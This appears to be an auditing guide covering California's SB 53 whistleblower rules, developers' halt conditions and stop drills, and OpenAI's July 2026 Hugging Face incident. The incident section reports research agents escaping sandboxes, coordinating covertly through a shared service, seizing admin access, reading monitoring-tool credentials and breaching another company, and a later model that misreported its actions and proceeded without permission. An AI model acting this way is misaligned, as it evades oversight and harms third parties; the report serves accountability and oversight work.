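California has made some of these promises legal requirements. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it also added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code, effective January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

The special protections apply only to a "covered employee", an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and certain thefts of model weights. A safety team member would normally qualify, but a billing engineer who happens to see an alarming test result probably would not. The word "employee" also appears to exclude contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion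 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed whom it protects.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the frontier AI law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

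The employee may take this information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside auditors, so an employee who tells a visiting auditor about a danger may have no protection under these rules. The auditor should find out what protection the company has promised before asking for candid interviews.

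Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which the statute preserves. But they lack specific protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues recount that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap before SB 53, in a June 2024 open letter. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Federal proposals to protect AI whistleblowers were still before Congress in August 2026.

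SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel, but only at large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. To use it, a covered employee need only believe in good faith that the information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update that person every month on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

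AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with these rules and found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. That doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking the law, because the statute requires companies to provide the updates and reports but doesn't require their policies to mention them. An auditor could check whether OpenAI complies by asking for the updates and the board papers. AIWI also treats a separate process for reports about senior leaders as a legal requirement, but SB 53, read literally, only removes the company's duty to inform the accused person. It doesn't create another reporting route, and this provision doesn't expressly forbid telling the accused.

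The rules on proof favour a covered employee who sues for retaliation. Under the codified section, which FindLaw reproduces, she must show that retaliation for her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A poor performance review is much stronger evidence if a manager wrote it before the report than after, so an auditor examining a dismissal should check each document's creation date and any later edits.

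### Records that show whether a channel works

There is almost no public evidence of how well these channels work in practice. Every company scored 0 in both editions for measuring how well its whistleblowing system performs. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and conduct internal and external reviews, which AIWI welcomed as the first such commitment by a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute notes that outside AI, companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

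An auditor with access to the company could ask for the following records.

| Measure | Records to request | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Log of all reports, with date, topic and whether the reporter was anonymous | More reports may mean more danger or more trust in the channel |
| Time to first reply | Message times from the hotline's own system | Software can send an instant acknowledgement of a report that nobody reads for a month |
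| Outcomes | Complete case files, and any change to the risk register, a procedure or a release | "Closed" may mean that investigators found nothing or that nobody looked |
| Retaliation | Complaints, plus reporters' pay, reviews and departures over the next year | The company can't follow the careers of anonymous reporters |
| Staff awareness | Training records and an anonymous survey run by an outside firm | Staff may know about the hotline and still not trust it |

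The retaliation records need the most care. Suppose 10% of a company's staff leave each year, and five of the 20 employees who made reports under their own names last year have since left. If reporting made no difference, the auditor would expect about two departures, and the chance of five or more would be about 4%. This is a good reason to read all five files and interview the people who left, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Some may have reported a problem because they were already unhappy, and left for the same reason.

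A channel with no reports is harder to assess, because the auditor doesn't know how many people had something to report. A survey can supply that number. Suppose 30 employees answer anonymously that they had a serious safety concern last year that their team didn't resolve. If each independently had even a 10% chance of using the hotline, the probability of no reports would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A lack of reports would then suggest that staff don't know about the hotline or don't trust it. If only three employees had such a concern, the probability would be 73%, and the auditor could learn very little from the lack of reports.

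The survey should also measure whether staff feel safe using the channel. The institute's benchmark for good practice is that at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". A company could pass comfortably even if many of the employees most likely to see a danger are afraid to report it, for example if 95% of the sales staff agree but only 40% of the people who test dangerous capabilities do.

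A hotline may also go unused because managers already respond well to concerns raised in other ways. OpenAI, for example, encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. The auditor can check this explanation by looking for warnings in meeting notes and messages and following each one to a decision. If she finds a dozen that nobody answered, and none that reached the hotline, the explanation is probably wrong.

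## Halt conditions in companies' safety frameworks

Several developers have promised in their safety frameworks to pause training or delay a release under stated conditions. How much an auditor can check depends on how those conditions are worded. If a company says it "will pause training" when a model solves 60% of a fixed set of hacking tasks, an auditor needs the scores, their dates and the log of the training run to check whether it kept that promise. If the company says only that it "may consider" a pause, an auditor can't find a breach, because the wording allows the company to continue training.

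METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and now surveys them. The December 2025 edition of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists conditions for halting release in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi-based G42), and only Cohere had neither.

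The frameworks included in the count differ greatly in wording. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", so managers who believe they can still find a safeguard need not stop. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### The promises in force in late 2026

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer version of its framework.

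| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, and either no rival is close to one or every rival at that level has strong safeguards | A model reaches a "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| What stops | "AI development and deployment", as far as necessary | "Further development"; at the lower "High" level, release waits for safeguards |
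| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can override | The board and a body of outside trustees must approve if comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in going ahead; otherwise they are only informed | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision |
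| What permits resumption | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, safeguards that match rivals', or the loss of a significant lead | OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's condition is easier to audit, because "halt further development" is an instruction that people either followed or didn't. The trigger is less clear, because the advisory group looks at test scores but decides by "holistic judgment", so two honest groups could reach different conclusions from the same results. The condition for resuming is also weak if read literally, since a company can specify a safeguard just by writing it down. Another passage in the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and an auditor should hold OpenAI to both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review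 on an online forum, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. An auditor could easily check the announcement, but checking whether OpenAI remains more protective would require information about the other developer's safeguards.

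Anthropic's halt conditions depend on its competitors from the start. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a comparable model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

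Outside those cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause. An auditor could look for minutes of the discussion, but even a brief discussion would satisfy the wording. The procedural promises are firmer: Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and if a decision relied on comparisons with competitors, the auditor can check whether the board and the trustees approved it.

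The version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that METR surveyed uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives groups with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". An auditor checking a decision that a model falls short of this level could not rely on a test score alone and would need the scenarios, the company's estimate of the harm without AI, and the increase that it counts as severe.

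### OpenAI's halt condition and Astra

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. Tests of Astra, a model in development, had shown large advances in hacking ability over several days. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and it announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the threshold.

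OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that some Astra training and testing met the company's new security requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. Development had therefore slowed rather than halted. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the capability, or that the new requirements were the safeguards its framework demanded. A critic could reply that the company had already invoked the framework, and that the framework uses the word "halt".

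An auditor could settle much of this dispute with three dated records: the advisory group's decisions, the written Critical standard, and a list of every Astra job that ran after 6 August. If a training job ran before the company had a written standard, the auditor should ask who allowed it and under which passage. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it when Astra approached that level.

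### How the promises have changed since 2023

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It wrote at the time that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR listed twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

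The 2023 policy was specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations, even a trivial delay. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of its policy changes, including an October 2024 review of the first year. The company had completed its latest evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The version it released that month extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed tests.

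The October 2024 version made other promises more flexible. A model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help now prompted further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic also replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests kept changing and fixed ones could miss new dangers. But an auditor can more easily check a score against a fixed threshold than judge the quality of an argument. The company still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

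Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pausing if it fell short. PC Gamer reported that the commitment was gone, and the July 2026 version of the policy largely supports this. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its two remaining promises to delay both depend on rivals.

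Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

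Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to say so openly than to break them silently later. Anthropic's own 2024 description of the policy supports the critics' account of what it had promised, but doesn't show whether keeping the promise would have made the world safer.

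Two later revisions affect what an auditor can check. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In July, it revised the definition of a "highly capable" model, which both remaining promises to delay depend on. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated to about twice its earlier pace, probably because AI is automating the research.

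Under the July revision, the second test compares the pace of progress with its earlier pace, not with what the pace would have been without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its former speed. The tools have doubled the pace of research, but the model doesn't meet the second test. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the definition has changed, an auditor who examines an old decision needs the version in force when it was made.

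### Auditing a stop that nobody has used

A halt condition may exist for years before anything triggers it. The auditor can still check whether the company would notice that a model had reached the threshold, whether somebody could order a stop, and whether the order would work.

An auditor should first check how the company measures whether a model has met a halt condition. Suppose a company promises to pause training if a model solves at least 24 of 40 hacking tasks (60%). The model's true success rate on such tasks is 65%, so the company ought to pause. By chance, the model would still solve 23 or fewer about 20% of the time. If staff may run the test three times, on fresh tasks each time, and report the lowest score, the chance that the reported score falls below the threshold rises to about 49%. The auditor should therefore ask for every run of the test, including abandoned ones, and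 find out who chose which score to report. The auditor also needs the dates of the tests, because a model may cross the threshold between two tests and train for weeks before anyone notices.

To check decision rights, the auditor reads the document that assigns the authority to order a stop and asks who currently holds it. If the only person with that authority is unreachable, for example on a flight, the company needs a deputy with the same powers. The auditor should also check whether the decision-maker's pay depends on a release date. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor could read every case in which leadership rejected the group's advice. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves development decisions and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the auditor would read those interpretations. Under the July 2026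 version of the policy, a staff report about that officer's conduct must reach at least one board member.

The technical means of stopping also need testing. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it could halt output from models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is useful, but the figure excludes any delay before the order is given. An auditor would also compare the list of jobs that the stop command covers with the computing records, since copies of a model may be running elsewhere. Software that automatically restarts failed jobs could also undo the stop.

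An unannounced drill tests all of this together. The auditor sends a false signal through the normal channel and records what people do. At least one person with authority over the system must know about the drill, so they can call it off if it causes trouble or a real emergency begins. The auditor should take times from the systems' logs, because participants tend to remember responding more calmly and quickly than they did.

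The invented drill below tests the duty manager's one-hour rule for register entries of severity 4 or above.

| Item in the drill record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Rule tested | Pause within one hour; version in force since 2 March |
| People who knew beforehand | Head of internal audit and head of infrastructure |
| Target | A small training run under the same controls as the largest one |
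| False signal | Register entry of severity 4, created at 21:14 on a Thursday |
| Decision | The duty manager opened the entry at 21:31, phoned the head of research at 21:36 and ordered the stop at 21:52 |
| Objections | The head of research asked her to wait until morning; she refused |
| Technical stop | Training ended 41 seconds after the order |
| Anything still running | A test job on another cluster used a copy of the model until 23:40 |
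| Resumption | The duty manager tried to restart the run alone, as the auditor had asked, and the system refused |
| Repairs | The head of infrastructure adds test jobs to the stop command by 30 June; the auditor repeats the drill in July |
| Evidence | System logs, phone records and the auditor's notes, kept for three years |

The company met its one-hour limit for the training run, but a copy of the model kept running for nearly two and a half hours after the signal. A faster stop command would hardly help, because people took 38 minutes to give the order and the machines took 41 seconds to carry it out. The record shows that the duty manager phoned her superior before using a power she already had. She overruled him this time, but the auditor should find out whether other managers would do the same.

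A few successful drills can't establish that a stop procedure is reliable. If it works in three drills out of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the sample of 59 alerts). More drills would give better evidence, but staff who face one every week may assume that a real alarm is another exercise. A company could instead run a few unannounced drills a year and use each to test something different, such as a night shift or an absent executive.

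Auditors will find it hardest to test whether executives would stop the company's next major product. They could give the executives a realistic set of alarming test results for that model, without warning, and ask them to decide within an hour whether to stop and to write down their reasons. This causes little disruption because no work has to stop, but it gives weaker evidence than a real decision would, since executives who know the decision is hypothetical can choose to halt without facing the consequences. It may still reveal that two executives each believe the other has the final say.

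Drills work best when a rule has a well-defined trigger and a time limit. Under the rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, for example, staff are expected to pause suspicious activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. A drill for Anthropic's conditional promises would have to start with invented evidence about competitors. It could test whether executives know which promise applies, but not whether they could obtain real evidence of that kind.

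### Binding promises while competitors continue

Anthropic's argument against a unilateral halt is strongest for long halts. A developer that paused for two years might lose its staff, customers and influence to less careful companies without much reducing the overall danger. The argument holds only if rivals would continue, they would be less careful, and the lost influence matters more than the danger from the developer's own model. The last condition is doubtful when the model could cause harm during training, for example by attacking outside systems, because the attack would be just as damaging however reckless rivals were.

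Companies have also stopped without a binding promise to do so. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), but Amodei could extend it if "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Together with the slowdown of Astra, this shows that developers will accept short delays while competitors continue, but it is poor evidence of what they would do if a stop had to last a year.

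An auditor could check that Anthropic waited six weeks, but whether the company is "satisfied" is a subjective judgment. If it releases the model in January, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the safeguards improved enough or the company got tired of waiting. Anthropic could make this checkable by writing down now which tests the safeguards must pass, and giving the list to someone who can't change it.

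California's SB 53 may encourage vaguer promises, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it. A strict halt condition in such a framework creates a legal risk that a statement that the developer "may consider" halting does not. Where legal requirements differ from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company addresses them in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). An auditor should check whether the promise to halt appears in the document that the law covers or only in the voluntary one.

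A company can commit to pausing and deciding whether to resume without committing to stay stopped. For example, a developer could commit to pausing training for 14 days whenever a model reaches a threshold. A board committee would then have to vote on whether to resume, record its reasons and disclose whether competition was one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI already have parts of this procedure. Anthropic requires board approval, and OpenAI has promised to announce if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. An auditor could check the pause, the vote and the disclosure without judging whether resuming was wise.

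A fixed pause limits the delay and requires the company to explain itself before continuing, so it seems better than either an indefinite halt that the company will abandon under pressure or a promise that it can't break. But managers who want to avoid even a two-week delay would have a reason to conclude that the model had not quite reached the threshold. The auditor would therefore have to examine near misses as closely as stops, starting with any model that scored just below the threshold and any test that somebody reran.

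## OpenAI's decisions to continue and to stop in the Hugging Face incident

Real decisions are better evidence about a stop procedure than drills, but companies rarely publish those decisions. OpenAI published several after a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During internal tests of hacking ability, the models escaped their isolated test environment, ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual safeguards.

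OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 focuses on how the models got in. It also gives the dates when staff noticed something wrong and describes what they did about it, which is the part an auditor of risk management needs.

### The warnings in May and June

The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, and they shared an internal service for installing software. On 12 May an agent used that service to leave a message for other agents. Others found it and began using the service as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had switched off internet access. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of this forbidden access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped a run in response.

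An escalation rule could have changed the outcome at this point only if it had a trigger that didn't depend on harm, such as "any internet access from an environment where it is switched off", and named a person outside the team to tell. A rule about reporting serious incidents would probably have failed, because the team may not have known of any harm. Stopping early would have had another benefit, because the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of the training runs behind the model.

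OpenAI already had a plan that could have covered the sighting. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which employees can escalate a potential incident. The company then assesses whether it qualifies, sets a severity and notifies the relevant internal teams. Because OpenAI publishes the framework to comply with SB 53, failing to follow the plan could have legal consequences. However, the framework covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", so a research team might have thought the plan didn't apply.

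OpenAI hasn't said whether the team told anyone. If the team told nobody, the company may need to train staff or widen the plan. If the team told a manager who did nothing, the manager's decision was at fault, and more training for the team won't help. An auditor would read the team's messages from late May and the list of incidents opened under the plan. The auditor would also ask the same questions about warnings that some staff gave months earlier.

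The next chance came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about network activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

It isn't clear whom the on-call staff advised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they "determined" that the run could continue, which would mean they made the decision. OpenAI's own wording is also consistent with somebody else having decided, perhaps without seeing the evidence. To establish who decided, an auditor would need the alert's ticket and the document setting out the on-call staff's powers.

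OpenAI doesn't give reasons for the advice either. The staff may have thought that a hacking test would produce suspicious traffic anyway, which is a reasonable but dangerous assumption. A rule could have changed their minds if it listed in advance which systems the agents may touch during each test and required the run to stop if they touched anything else, whether or not it looked harmful. The rule would also have needed to require a search of every system the agents had reached, because agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, and OpenAI doesn't report finding this until 5 July.

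### What the leaders on 5 July did not know

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the shared service offline. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the service was no longer under OpenAI's control. They opened a security incident, took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version that blocked the known weakness. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

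OpenAI had therefore interrupted its tests six days before the break-in, but restarted them too soon. The responders had closed the entry route they knew about but hadn't found out why the agents kept looking for one.

According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet a team had seen the board in late May, and on-call responders had seen it eight days before the incident. The most important finding for auditors is that people in the company had noticed most of what the leaders needed to know, but this information hadn't reached the leaders by the time the tests restarted.

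One explanation is that each group saw a different kind of problem. The team in May saw a model behaving oddly, the on-call staff in June saw a network alert, and the responders in July saw a broken server with an intruder in it. Each description was accurate, but together they show that models repeatedly got around their limits and passed on what they learned, which rebuilding a server can't fix. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

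An auditor who examines incidents one at a time would probably miss this failure. The file for 5 July may look good, since responders had a rebuilt service running within six hours of opening the incident and told the software's developer about the weakness the next day. The leaders could honestly tell an interviewer they acted on everything they knew. The auditor would have to start with the earliest sightings, in the May team's messages and the June ticket, and trace whether each one reached whoever approved the restart. She should also check the leaders' inboxes, because "not apparent" might mean nobody told them or they hadn't read a ticket in their own queue.

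A risk register could have connected the three sightings. Suppose the team in May had opened an entry for agents that reach the internet or contact one another when their settings forbid it, with the shared service listed as the affected system and the head of research infrastructure as the owner. Suppose the entry also required the hacking tests to stop after a second sighting by anyone, and not to restart until the owner had explained every sighting. On 27 June, the on-call staff could then have looked up the service, found the entry and stopped the run. If they had forgotten to look, the incident leader would have had another chance on 5 July, because the service that had just failed was the one named in the entry.

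This depends heavily on how people describe the problems they record. If the team had recorded this one as "model cheats on tasks", a responder repairing a server at the weekend would never have found it. The owner might also have looked at the rebuilt service and approved the restart anyway, but she would have known about the sightings in May and June.

### From the alert on 19 July to the stop

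Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI didn't yet know that the intruder was its own research model when it asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the shared service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. On 20 July the company linked its investigation to Hugging Face's, and it announced the next day that it was responsible.

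The delay had a practical cause that a time limit alone wouldn't remove. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, so at first they may not have known which runs to stop. A useful rule would cover that case, for example by requiring responders to pause every job that can reach the affected system until somebody identifies the source. That would interrupt a lot of unrelated work, and a responder on a Sunday afternoon is unlikely to accept the disruption on the company's behalf, so the company would have to accept it in advance.

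OpenAI also took time to find everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. An auditor would check the computing records for versions left running like this.

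### The new rules and how to test them

OpenAI announced new rules for detecting and stopping dangerous activity. The technical report lists them under the heading "Changes made", although OpenAI writes in the text below it that it "is developing" some of them. The table uses the status given in the text. The monitoring in the first row is automated software that examines agents' actions and their chain of thought, which is the reasoning they write down as they work.

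| Rule | Status on 26 August 2026 | Audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | Required, with deployment still expanding | Compare the jobs in the computing records with the jobs the monitor covered |
| Notify security and research staff within 30 minutes | In place as a goal | For each alert, compare the times of the activity, the flag and the message |
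| Page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | In place | Send a harmless test alert at 3 a.m. on a public holiday and time the reply |
| Pause the activity if responders can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the page | In place as an expectation | Read every severe alert and check the system logs for a pause wherever doubt remained |
| End an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page | Being built | Leave a page unanswered in a drill |
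| Set severity levels that trigger escalation | Being built | Give staff the facts of May, June and July in disguise and see what the levels require |
| Clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart | Being built | Ask several responders separately who holds each power and compare their answers |
| Halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task | Being built | Halt one type in a drill, then look for copies that are still running |

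OpenAI may have completed some of the unfinished items by now. It said in November that it could halt research models within 35 seconds, which suggests that it has at least some of the tools for stopping work quickly.

The 30-minute pause rule is the most valuable of these because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June the run continued because nobody made a case for stopping it. Under the new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. If staff had applied this rule to the 19 July alert, and had known which runs to pause, they would have paused them by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

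But an auditor should find out how OpenAI defines a false positive. The alert on 27 June was accurate, and responders confirmed what the agents were doing. If "false positive" means that the activity didn't happen, the new rule would have stopped the run. If the term also covers real activity that seems harmless, the same staff could have reached the same conclusion and closed the alert in ten minutes. The auditor should check how many of the alerts that staff closed as false positives described real activity.

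It is also unclear which alerts the pause rule covers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, ties the rule to the company's chain-of-thought monitoring. But the alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool, and the warning in May came from people, whose warnings don't trigger a page. The planned severity levels would cover security signals, and a planned escalation procedure would cover what employees notice, but both were unfinished in August. So the rules already in force might not have applied to any of the three warnings as staff received them.

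OpenAI says that better monitoring would have led to an earlier stop. Chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the evaluations involved in the incident, and the company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour, so they would naturally do well on it. An earlier page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in.

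The first rule in the table has its own weakness. It applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so somebody has to judge how capable a new research model is before running the tests meant to measure that. OpenAI said monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which gives a team with a tight budget a reason to argue that its model falls below the threshold. The auditor should ask who makes that judgement and, here too, check the models judged to fall just below the threshold.

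Similarly, the 30-minute goal for notifying staff counts from when the monitoring system flags concerning activity. A company could meet it every time even if the system took six hours to detect the activity, so the audit test also includes the time of the activity itself.

### The slowdown and the cancelled release

OpenAI's later stops were much larger. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI reported that immediately after the incident it had paused research use of its most advanced models wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it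 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI has given different accounts of why it paused training. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it also cited the hacking ability of Astra, which had no part in the incident. In its statement of 1 September, it wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to strengthen its systems. Both reasons can be true, but an auditor needs to know which rule required the pause or who ordered it, because that determines the conditions for ending it. The original order, with its date and author, would show this.

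The restart on 28 August deserves the same attention as the one on 7 July. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behaved, and described the rules on who may approve a restart as unfinished. Two days later it restarted the run, and it later said that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The requirements for that run may well have been ready, and two days is long enough to finish a nearly complete review. An auditor would ask who signed the approval, what evidence they had, and whether anybody told them about open problems elsewhere in the company.

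Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by the technology site tbreak, dismissed the pause as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own promises are enough if no government checks them. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but thought that the details and follow-through would matter. An auditor with access to the training logs could at least check whether the pause took place and lasted two weeks.

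OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The quotation in the title is from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the problems during internal testing, days or weeks before the planned launch. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission.

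Here a warning from staff reached people who could act on it, and they acted. The approval process may have helped, because somebody must approve a release at a fixed point. A test that is already running continues unless somebody objects, so there is no set point at which anyone must consider a warning about it. The cancelled release is therefore good evidence about OpenAI's release decisions but little evidence about whether on-call staff would now stop a run. An auditor would also ask for a written copy of the "bar", dated before the test results came in.

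In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI set out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases in which models behave in unintended ways, and described six from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. An auditor could check that each of the six published cases has an internal entry with an owner and dates. It would be more useful to start from old alerts and staff messages and look for cases that should be on the list but aren't.

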